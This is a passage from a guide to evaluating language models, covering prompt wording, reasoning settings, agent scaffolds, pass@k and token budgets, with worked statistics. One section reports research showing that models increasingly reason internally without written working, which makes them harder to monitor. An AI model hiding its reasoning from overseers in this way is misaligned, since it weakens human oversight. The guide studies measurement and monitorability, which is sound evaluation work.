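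The effect of wording depends on which part of the prompt changes. Sprague and colleagues tried several phrases for asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason and found that they made little difference on average and that none was consistently best. Wei and colleagues had three people write the reasoning in the examples, one of them in two styles, and every version beat examples without reasoning by a wide margin.

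The order of the examples has had much larger effects. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the same few examples changed GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4% at judging whether film reviews were positive, where guessing scores about 50%. GPT-3 is an old model, and later ones may be less sensitive to order, but trying a few orders takes little work.

How a task is presented can matter even for current models. Pan, Li and Tang (2026), in *ComplexityWorld*, gave models planning and arrangement puzzles, such as placing cameras to cover every target, first as a picture and then as a written list of the objects and rules. The 234 puzzles, the parser and the token limit stayed the same. The list raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 21.4 points, to 93.6%, and Qwen3.7-Plus's by 40.6 points, to 78.2%. The two versions differ in more than wording, because the list removes the need to interpret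 a picture. A low score on the pictures is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot solve the puzzles.

Pan and colleagues also ran a control that suits most baselines. They gave Qwen the instruction and the answer format without the puzzle itself, and it solved none of the 234 puzzles. On a multiple-choice test, the same control would show whether a model can guess the answers from the options alone.

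A practical approach is to write three to five versions of the prompt for each of the four conditions, try them on the development set, and report the spread in scores. The floor should come from a typical version rather than the worst. Each condition should get about the same amount of work. Otherwise, the difference in scores between a carefully tuned reasoning prompt and a hastily written direct one partly reflects the evaluator's effort.

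### Reasoning models

Reasoning models reason without being prompted to, so there is little reason to expect Kojima's "Let's think step by step" to help much. The instruction may still lengthen the visible explanation or conflict with a format the model learned in training. An evaluator can check its effect by running each reasoning setting with and without it. If changing the setting moves the score by 20 points and adding the instruction moves it by 1, it makes more sense to study the setting.

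Reasoning also seems useful beyond school mathematics. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine conventional and reasoning models on tasks including science questions, calendar planning, navigation and spatial problems, and found that step-by-step work could help on every task. Most of these tasks have definite rules and checkable answers, so the finding extends the pattern in Sprague's data more than it contradicts it.

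The evaluator should vary the reasoning setting as part of the experiment, running the same prompt at each level from off to the maximum. A setting named "high" means different amounts of reasoning at different companies, and an automatic setting lets the model or the provider decide the amount, so the number of reasoning tokens the model used is a better basis for comparison. Very large reasoning budgets raise further problems of cost and stopping rules, but even a cheap baseline should include more than one level.

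Published labels can obscure this. Pan and colleagues describe their main results as "direct inference", meaning one response without tools or an agent loop. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its "xhigh" reasoning effort, and the other three models on automatic settings. Sol solved 75.6% of the 390 puzzles in the main test, and the others solved 24.4% to 39.5%. Some of that gap may come from the settings, and none of these scores is a direct-answer baseline in the sense used here.

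### Why "reasoning off" still leaves reasoning

Turning off the reasoning setting stops the model from writing a separate chain of thought. The model may still reason in the visible reply, where the evaluator can see and limit that reasoning. The evaluator cannot switch off the computation inside the model's layers, which has become much more powerful.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) measured how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The models tested before it had solved problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes at most. Even AISI's earlier, lower estimate for Astra is far above what the label "no reasoning" would suggest.

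Better general training seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. The direct-answer baseline will therefore tend to rise with each model generation, even if nobody tries to improve it.

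This complicates comparisons over time. Suppose an older model scores 20% with direct answers and 60% with written reasoning, while its successor scores 50% and 70%. The gain from written reasoning has halved, from 40 points to 20, although the new model is better in both conditions. A small gain may mean that the task needs little reasoning, or that the model now does much of it internally. The direct-answer condition is therefore more accurately labelled "no written reasoning" than "no reasoning".

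### A worked comparison

Suppose the evaluator runs M-Large on the same 240 programs with reasoning off, still without tools or examples, and tells it to reply with only the input. It now exploits 9 programs instead of 24. Because both conditions used the same programs, the evaluator can sort them by the pair of results:

| | Exploited with reasoning | Not exploited with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
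| Exploited directly | 7 | 2 |
| Not exploited directly | 17 | 214 |

Only the 19 programs on which the conditions disagree affect the difference. Let $b = 17$ be the number exploited only with reasoning, $c = 2$ the number exploited only directly, and $n = 240$. The estimated gain is

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{15}{240} = 6.25 \text{ points}$$

and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{18.06}}{240} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

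An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 2.8 to 9.7 points. Reasoning very probably helps, but the data are about as consistent with a modest gain as with a large one. If the evaluator had used a different random set of 240 programs for each condition and got the same two scores, the margin would have been about 4.5 points either way instead of 3.5. Pairing narrows the margin because neither condition can get easier programs by chance.

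The formula is rough with so few disagreements. Sprague and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, which also works for partial credit and for averages over several runs. Here, a computer would draw 240 programs at random from the original 240, allowing repeats and keeping each program's two results together, and calculate the difference. It would repeat this thousands of times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. If the 240 programs are 60 programs in four versions each, the computer should draw whole groups of four, because versions of the same program are not independent evidence.

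None of this corrects for a faulty parser. Suppose that on 6 of the 17 programs, M-Large's direct reply contained a working input in quotation marks, and the parser included the quotation marks in what it passed to the program. Once the parser is fixed, direct answers succeed on 15 programs, and the gain from reasoning falls to 3.75 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 6.7. The evaluator could have found the fault in an hour by reading both replies for each of the 19 programs where the two conditions had different outcomes.

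## Building an agent scaffold

M-Large exploited 24 of the 240 programs when it could only write an answer, and 101 when a scaffold let the same weights use a compiler and a debugger. Scaffolds can raise a score a lot, but the gain varies widely between models and tasks, and the evidence on what makes a good scaffold is mixed.

### One task through the loop

The core of a scaffold is a loop. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the output to the conversation before calling the model again. Evaluators call this design ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting".

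One real task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects, where the model has to repair the code. Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepted usernames that ended in a line break. A run might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the problem report, the location of the code, the tools and the token budget.
2. The model searches the code for the username check, and the output names one file.
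3. The model opens the file and finds two patterns that usernames must match, both ending in `$`. In Python, that symbol also matches just before a final line break.
4. The model writes a short script that checks the name "alice" followed by a line break. Django accepts the name, which confirms the fault.
5. The model replaces `$` in both patterns with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, and runs the script again. Django now rejects the name.
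6. The model submits its work, and the evaluator runs tests that the model has not seen.

Without the loop, the model would have to guess what the file contains and could not check its repair.

### Which parts to add first

The loop, a command line and a way to submit make a usable first version. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI describes how it runs the benchmark. Its scaffold adds only two file-editing tools, in the styles that Anthropic and OpenAI use, and a reminder after each turn of how many tokens remain.

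The choice of tools can make a score too low or too high. A model that cannot open a spreadsheet will fail questions about its contents, however well it reasons. In the Django task, a model with internet access could look up the published fix. Epoch AI therefore cuts off the network and deletes each project's history from after the problem report.

Long runs also need context management, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The scaffold normally resends the whole conversation with every call. If each turn adds $k$ tokens, then after $n$ calls the model has read about

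$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 2,000 tokens per turn, a conversation of 50 turns is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model reads 2.55 million in total.

The simplest way to handle a conversation that grows too long is truncation, which means deleting old messages. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who forecast the scores of AI agents, deleted the oldest messages other than the instructions. The model may then repeat a repair it has already tried, because the record of the first attempt is gone. Replacing the old messages with a summary preserves the main events, but may lose an exact error message or file name that the model needs later.

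Planning and review roles can wait until the simpler parts of the scaffold work. A planner writes a list of steps before the model acts, and a reviewer checks the result and can send it back. A model may keep following a plan when it should change course. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. A reviewer is usually another call to the same model, so it may miss an error for the same reason the model made it.

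The submission step needs an explicit signal, such as a tool that the model calls with its final answer. METR found that GPT-5 ended many runs by writing a report to a nonexistent user and offering further help. If a scaffold treats such a message as a question and waits for a reply, finished work may go unscored. Epoch AI's scaffold submits the current code when the budget runs out.

Adding components to a scaffold does not reliably improve it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 4 or 4.5, the minimal mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% and the full-featured OpenHands scored 77.6%. The survey concludes that well-designed tools matter more than the number of features. The comparison is rough because different teams ran the tests, with different settings and sometimes different model versions.

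### Three scaffolds on GAIA

A more controlled comparison comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace, an independent researcher, tested five models on 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, with three attempts per question. Each model ran in three scaffolds:

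- ReAct, the plain loop.
- Planner–actor–rater, in which a planner writes a short plan, an actor carries it out with tools, and a rater either accepts the answer or asks for more work.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes one detailed plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without an error. Most of the errors came from one software fault, which affected only Anthropic's models in the two scaffolds with planners. Where a cell below has two figures, the first counts runs with this fault as failures and the second excludes them.

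| Model, Level 2 | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% / 83.7% | 65.5% / 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% / 74.4% | 59.7% / 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% / 50.7% | 22.5% / 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus gained 28 points from the best scaffold with the faulty runs removed, and 14 with them included. Starace regards 28 as the corrected figure, but removing the runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others, which is untested because none were rerun without the fault. With planner–actor–rater, the fault affected 43 of Opus's 258 attempts. The gain could be anywhere from 14 points, if all 43 would otherwise have failed, to 31, if all would have succeeded.

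The 13.7-point gap on questions that every combination of model and scaffold completed at least once is inconclusive, because that analysis still counts the faulty runs as failures.

The fault was partly a problem of context management. In some runs, the evaluation software trimmed old tool calls that contained web addresses. Anthropic's page-fetching tool then returned an error because the address no longer appeared in the conversation, and the run ended.

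A second caveat is that the ReAct baseline had a different prompt and different tools. It had a web browser, while the two scaffolds with planners had the same search tool and text editor as each other. The gap between ReAct and the others therefore combines the effects of the loop's structure and the tools. Opus's scores in the two scaffolds with planners differed by only 1 point without the faulty runs, or 4 with them. Most of Opus's gain could have come from better tools rather than from planning or review.

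Scaffold structure did matter for some models. In the comparison of the same two scaffolds, Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater (excluding the faulty runs), and Gemini scored 11 points lower. On the easier Level 1 questions, Haiku scored 45.9% with ReAct and 22.6% with planner-then-executor. A weak model may do worse if it commits to a plan before seeing any evidence than if it has no plan.

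Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off. The study's registered plan had called for reasoning, but pilot runs showed that its cost was hard to predict. A separate planning step may make up for missing reasoning, in which case the scaffolds would differ less with reasoning on, but the experiment did not test this.

The gaps also look somewhat larger than they are, because Starace subtracts the lowest of three scores from the highest. That difference cannot be negative, so chance alone produces a positive gap. For GPT-5.5, the interval for the difference between any two of its scaffolds includes zero, even though its overall gap of 6 points has an interval from 2 to 13. Opus's gap is too large to explain this way.

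Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the three Claude models at Level 2, Opus had the largest gap when the faulty runs were excluded, but Haiku had the largest when they were included. GPT-5.5, the best model under ReAct, had the smallest gap of all five models. These results don't firmly establish whether better models need less elicitation.

### METR's comparison with commercial scaffolds

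METR reported a quite different result in February 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Sceptics had suggested METR's general-purpose scaffolds held models back, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put much more work into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, METR's own scaffold. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before every action, several actors propose actions, and several raters choose among them. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

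To check some explanations for this, METR read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse than its own, and rescored correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also gave Opus in Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might suit Codex better, and it says its adaptations of both products were still rough.

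Time horizons have wide confidence intervals, so METR could have missed a moderate advantage for either scaffold, and a figure of 50.7% does not show that the two are equally good. The results are still evidence against the idea that METR's scaffolds fail to elicit a large part of what these two models can do.

### Why the results differ

METR compared working scaffolds that could all run commands and edit files, whereas the GAIA baseline had different tools from the scaffolds it was compared with. Adding something the model needs and lacks can raise its score a lot, while replacing an adequate scaffold with a more elaborate one may do little. This would also explain why Opus scored about the same in the two GAIA scaffolds that shared a tool set, but not why Haiku's and Gemini's scores differed between those two.

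The kind of task also matters. Claude Code is mainly for people who check in on its work, while METR's agents worked alone, but this difference does not predict when Claude Code will help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, the model METR tested (Opus 4.5) scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

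In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how closely model rankings from two different scaffolds would agree on each of 22 agent benchmarks. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, where 1 means complete agreement. A study of one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how much scaffolds matter on others.

Sometimes a scaffold does not address the main difficulty. On Pan and colleagues' picture puzzles, Codex raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 7.4 points compared with a single reply, and MiMo Code raised MiMo-v2.5's by 3.8, even though both agents had more tools and computation. Sol gained almost three times as much when it received the same kinds of puzzle as written lists instead of pictures.

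Small samples can exaggerate the differences between scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service benchmark by 27 points. The test had only 15 tasks, so 27 points was a difference of four tasks.

An evaluator who wants a high score should try at least two scaffolds that differ in their tools as well as their structure, and pick the best one for each model. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so using either scaffold for both models would probably put one at a disadvantage.

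### How the gap on SWE-bench Verified changed

Scaffolds once made a much larger difference to software tasks. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, a Python session and a file editor, and it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold with the same model solved 62.2%. Such scaffolds typically used more computation, prompts written for the benchmark, and separate stages for locating a bug, writing tests and trying again.

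Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026. They expected the best models to reach 54% with their simple scaffold (low elicitation) and 87% with the best available scaffolds (high elicitation). On Cybench, a set of computer security tasks, they forecast 55% and 66%. They thought this gap was smaller because people had put much less effort into scaffolds for Cybench. An elicitation gap measured this way depends partly on how much work other people have put into scaffolds for the benchmark.

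The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The high forecast was slightly too optimistic, but the low one was far too pessimistic, since even mini-SWE-agent had reached 76.8% with an Opus model. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for the growing use of computation at test time. Reasoning models may now do much of the planning and checking that elaborate scaffolds used to impose.

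Flaws in the benchmark could also have narrowed the gaps between scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently and found serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct repairs, in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, which leaves little room for one scaffold to beat another.

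Some models have also seen the answers in training. Given only the ID of the Django task above, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the repair, including the change from `$` to `\Z`. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels the original benchmark "Flawed". Scores near the top can no longer be used to tell whether scaffolds still matter.

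### What a scaffold can compute that its model cannot

Models might eventually not need scaffolds if they can learn to plan and check their own work. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves that this has limits for models that write little or no reasoning.

One example is finding a route through a network of one-way streets. The model does only the easy step of looking up whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, beginning with the starting point. For each junction on the list, it queries the model about every other junction and adds any new ones that can be reached directly. It continues until it reaches the destination or has no junctions left to check. With $N$ junctions, this takes at most $N^2$ queries and very little memory.

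Without the scaffold, the model must read the whole map and decide whether a route exists. Its fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can take before it answers. Such a model can solve only problems in the complexity class $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, $\mathsf{NL}$, and most theorists believe that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ does not contain all of $\mathsf{NL}$. If they are right, no such model can solve every route-finding problem, regardless of its training.

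A short chain of thought does not help. Suppose the model may write $c \log_2 n$ symbols from an alphabet of $s$ symbols, where $n$ is the size of the map. The number of possible chains is

$$s^{\,c \log_2 n} = n^{\,c \log_2 s}$$

which grows only as a fixed power of $n$. A circuit of moderate size could check all of them side by side, so the model with its short chain still cannot do more than $\mathsf{TC}^0$ allows.

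The proof does not cover models that write at length. A model with a long enough chain of thought could carry out the search itself, and current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. The result also covers all possible maps as their size grows without limit, so it does not show that a particular model must fail any practical task.

Gai and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, write many solutions to competition mathematics problems and combine them in stages. With 85 calls per problem, it scored 43.6%. They then trained a copy of the model on transcripts of such runs to do all the steps in a single reply, and its score levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. In a separate test on arithmetic, a longer chain of thought also closed the gap.

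Fine-tuning a model on an agent's successful runs may not capture everything the agent could do, so evaluators may need to test the scaffold and the fine-tuned model separately, and then together.

### The model's score or the system's

In the route-finding example, the model only looks up streets, and an ordinary search program finds the route. The system as a whole can clearly find routes, but it would be odd to credit the model with that ability.

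Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked stronger models to write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could work out what people in a story or a household scene believe and want. The best scaffold raised its average score from 0.49 to 0.91 without changing its weights. Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, using a separate procedure for each benchmark and enforcing the answer format. On one of the four benchmarks, the best scaffolds reduced the questions to a set of rules. The score of 0.91 is therefore good evidence of how well the model and scaffold perform together, but it does little to show that GPT-5.4-mini itself can keep track of other people's beliefs.

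Whether an evaluation needs to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's depends on the claim. An attacker or a customer doesn't care which part of the system produces the result, so the whole system's score is the relevant one for them. But a developer who wants to know whether a new training method worked has to separate the two.

Rankings of models need the most care because they can change with the scaffold. On GAIA's Level 2, GPT-5.5 scored 7 points higher than Gemini with a ReAct scaffold but 4 points lower with a planner-then-executor scaffold. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliable benchmark rankings would be, on a scale up to 1, if evaluators repeated the test under new conditions. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models.

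Adding tasks does little to fix this. Let $\sigma_M^2$ be the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance that arises because particular models suit particular scaffolds. With $n_a$ scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the model ranking can rise only to

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n_a}$$

If the two variances are equal, the ceiling on reliability is 0.67 with two scaffolds, and raising it to 0.9 takes nine. On the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Many of those benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds, so these estimates are uncertain.

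A simple way to test how much a scaffold contributes is to run a much weaker model in it. Suppose the evaluator runs M-Small in M-Large's scaffold on the same 240 programs. If M-Small exploits 95 of them, close to M-Large's 101, then either the scaffold accounts for most of M-Large's success or the tasks need little skill once a model has a debugger. If M-Small exploits only 12, M-Large contributes something the scaffold cannot supply.

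## Setting the budget of tokens, attempts and feedback

M-Large exploited 42% of the programs in one attempt of up to 5 million tokens, and 66% within five such attempts without feedback. The evaluator sets how many tokens each attempt may use, how many attempts the model gets, and what feedback it receives after each answer. Changing any of these settings can change the score, even if the model, prompt and tools stay the same.

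An attempt here means a run that starts with no memory of earlier runs. The evaluator can let the model submit several answers within one attempt, each building on the work so far. Serial scaling means giving more tokens to a single attempt, and parallel scaling means spreading them over independent attempts.

### Counting success over several attempts

Evaluators summarise repeated attempts with pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts solves a task, averaged over the tasks. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving task $i$ in one attempt and there are $N$ tasks, then

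$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$, so its pass@100 is about 87%.

The calculation works task by task, and applying it to an average score can greatly overestimate success over repeated attempts. A model that always solves 2 tasks out of 100 and never solves the others also averages 2%, but its pass@100 is still 2%. M-Large falls between these extremes. If it had a 42% chance of exploiting each program on every attempt, it would have exploited about 93% of them within five attempts. It exploited only 66%, so some programs must be much harder for it than others.

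Running exactly $k$ attempts and noting whether any succeeded gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead ran $n$ attempts per task, with $n \ge k$, and counted the $c$ successes. Their estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain at least one success:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

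Substituting the observed rate $c/n$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives estimates that are too low on average. With a true rate of 2% and $n = k = 100$, this shortcut averages about 72% instead of 87%.

The pass@k formula requires the attempts to be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a crude violation, in which evaluators count each test case for a single program as a separate attempt. The attempts also need some variety. One of Chen and colleagues' models did best at a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, so an evaluator who tunes the temperature for one attempt may understate pass@100.

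### Finding the right answer among many

An attacker with a copy of a vulnerable program can run each input and see whether it works, so the 87% figure is relevant if the attacker can make 100 attempts. It is the wrong figure for an attack on a live system where the first failure raises an alarm, and for any question where nobody can tell which of the 100 answers is right.

The number of samples and the method of choosing among them can change a score a lot. Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, solved 37.7% of their problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when they used the unit tests to choose a sample, but only 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability.

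Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 competition mathematics problems from Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When the final answer was chosen by majority vote or with a trained scoring model, the same increase raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

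A very large $k$ also makes it easier to score by guessing. On the same kind of mathematics problem, where only the final answer counts, the score of a model with 160 million parameters rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. On programming contests, where the code has to pass tests, every model in its family still scored zero. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training, but lucky guesses on the mathematics problems probably explain part of the difference.

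Even automatic checkers sometimes accept wrong answers, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* argues that extra attempts cannot fix this. If 2% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts all of those and 1% of the wrong ones, about a third of the accepted answers will be wrong, however many answers the model produces. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises remeasuring a checker's error rates whenever the model changes.

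### AISI's study of seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI studied all three settings in June 2026. Their main experiment used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all at high reasoning effort in the same ReAct scaffold. The five benchmarks were Terminal-Bench (command-line work), SWE-bench Pro (software repairs), FrontierMath (expert mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations).

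Each model attempted each task five times without feedback and five times with it. Without feedback, the reply to every submission was "Your answer has been saved". With feedback, the model learned whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. A fully correct answer then ended the attempt. The scaffold summarised earlier messages when a conversation passed 130,000 tokens. It accepted up to 999 submissions, but stopped a model that kept submitting essentially the same answer.

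The study also reused results from two security benchmarks, on which the models always had feedback. Ten models had up to 50 million tokens per attempt at each of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden string. Five had up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The whole study covered twelve different models.

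The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the top of the usual range to the study's limit. The last column converts that gain to a common scale, assuming scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
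| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath result is fragile because a gain of 11.7 points on 12 tasks is only about 1.4 tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that newer models may have trained on some of the public problems. Models differed widely on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, with a reported spread of 10 to 11 points around each average.

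Terminal-Bench looks nearly flat only because its budget rose by just 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath. The baseline of 7.3 million tokens is high because it corresponds to the longest time limit for any task, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget reaches 10 million.

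### Reading a success curve

The study's main tool is the cumulative success curve. For each attempt, the evaluator records how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The curve's height at a budget $t$ is the share of attempts that succeeded within $t$ tokens. An attempt that succeeds after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at 2 million and a success at 5 million, so one set of long runs gives a score for every smaller budget.

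To judge whether the curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope over the last doubling before the limit:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y$ is the score in per cent, and the slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at the limit of 10 million, the slope is $3/0.301$, or about 10. Growth counts as weak in the study only when the slope is below 1, so this curve has not flattened. If the slope stayed the same, the score would reach about 53% at 100 million tokens.

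By this rule, all six models on Terminal-Bench were still improving at the limit, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag challenges and three of the five on The Last Ones. Every model had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget. The other three benchmarks gave mixed results.

The threshold is too fine for some of the data. A slope of 1 is a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes can change a curve from "flat" to rising. On FrontierMath's 12 tasks, a single late success produces a slope of about 5.5.

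The stopping rules can also flatten a curve. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended before the token limit because the model repeated itself. A scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have scored higher with the same budget.

METR (2026) notes that a model may work differently if it knows its budget. A model's score 1 million tokens into a run with a 10-million-token limit may therefore be lower than if the evaluator had told it to finish within 1 million. METR recommends telling agents their budget, but says nobody knows how large the effect is.

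### What feedback changes

Letting models submit again raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The figures below compare the first submission's score with the highest cumulative score. They come from the same runs as the token gains above, so the two sets of gains cannot be added.

| Benchmark | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 points | 9.3 points |
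| SWE-bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback that an answer is wrong rules it out and prompts the model to keep trying, and scores kept rising for 12 or 13 submissions. With that many submissions, the test measures whether the right answer is among the model's first dozen or so ideas, whereas a test with one submission measures whether the model can pick the best one.

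Even the scores without feedback are too high for many uses. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submission was correct, although the model was never told which one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-bench Pro, because models kept correct repairs once they had found them.

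Some real users have this kind of feedback. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, a programmer can run a test suite, and a mathematician can submit a formal proof to a proof checker. A patient asking about symptoms has nothing comparable, and people who ask questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam usually do so because they don't know the answer. The 25-point gain is therefore weak evidence of what most of them would get. Even programmers' own tests may miss faults that a benchmark's hidden tests would catch.

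For the buffer tasks, an evaluator modelling an attacker who has a copy of the program should tell M-Large whether each input worked. M-Large scored 66% within five attempts without this feedback, so that score may understate what such an attacker could achieve.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator with a budget of 10 million tokens for a task can use them all on one attempt or split them between ten. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches at each benchmark's full budget. Splitting raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. It added only 6 points on Terminal-Bench and 3 each on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro.

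Short attempts fail on long tasks. If finding and fixing a bug takes 3 million tokens, ten attempts of 1 million will all run out of tokens. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that success on a single task stays near zero below the length a solution needs, rises sharply around that length and then levels off. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, likewise found that the number of tokens needed to succeed at a given task varies little. A benchmark's overall success rate can still rise smoothly with the token budget because its tasks need different numbers of tokens.

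This fits the budgets at which ten attempts began to beat one, which were about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, and several million or more on the other three benchmarks. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

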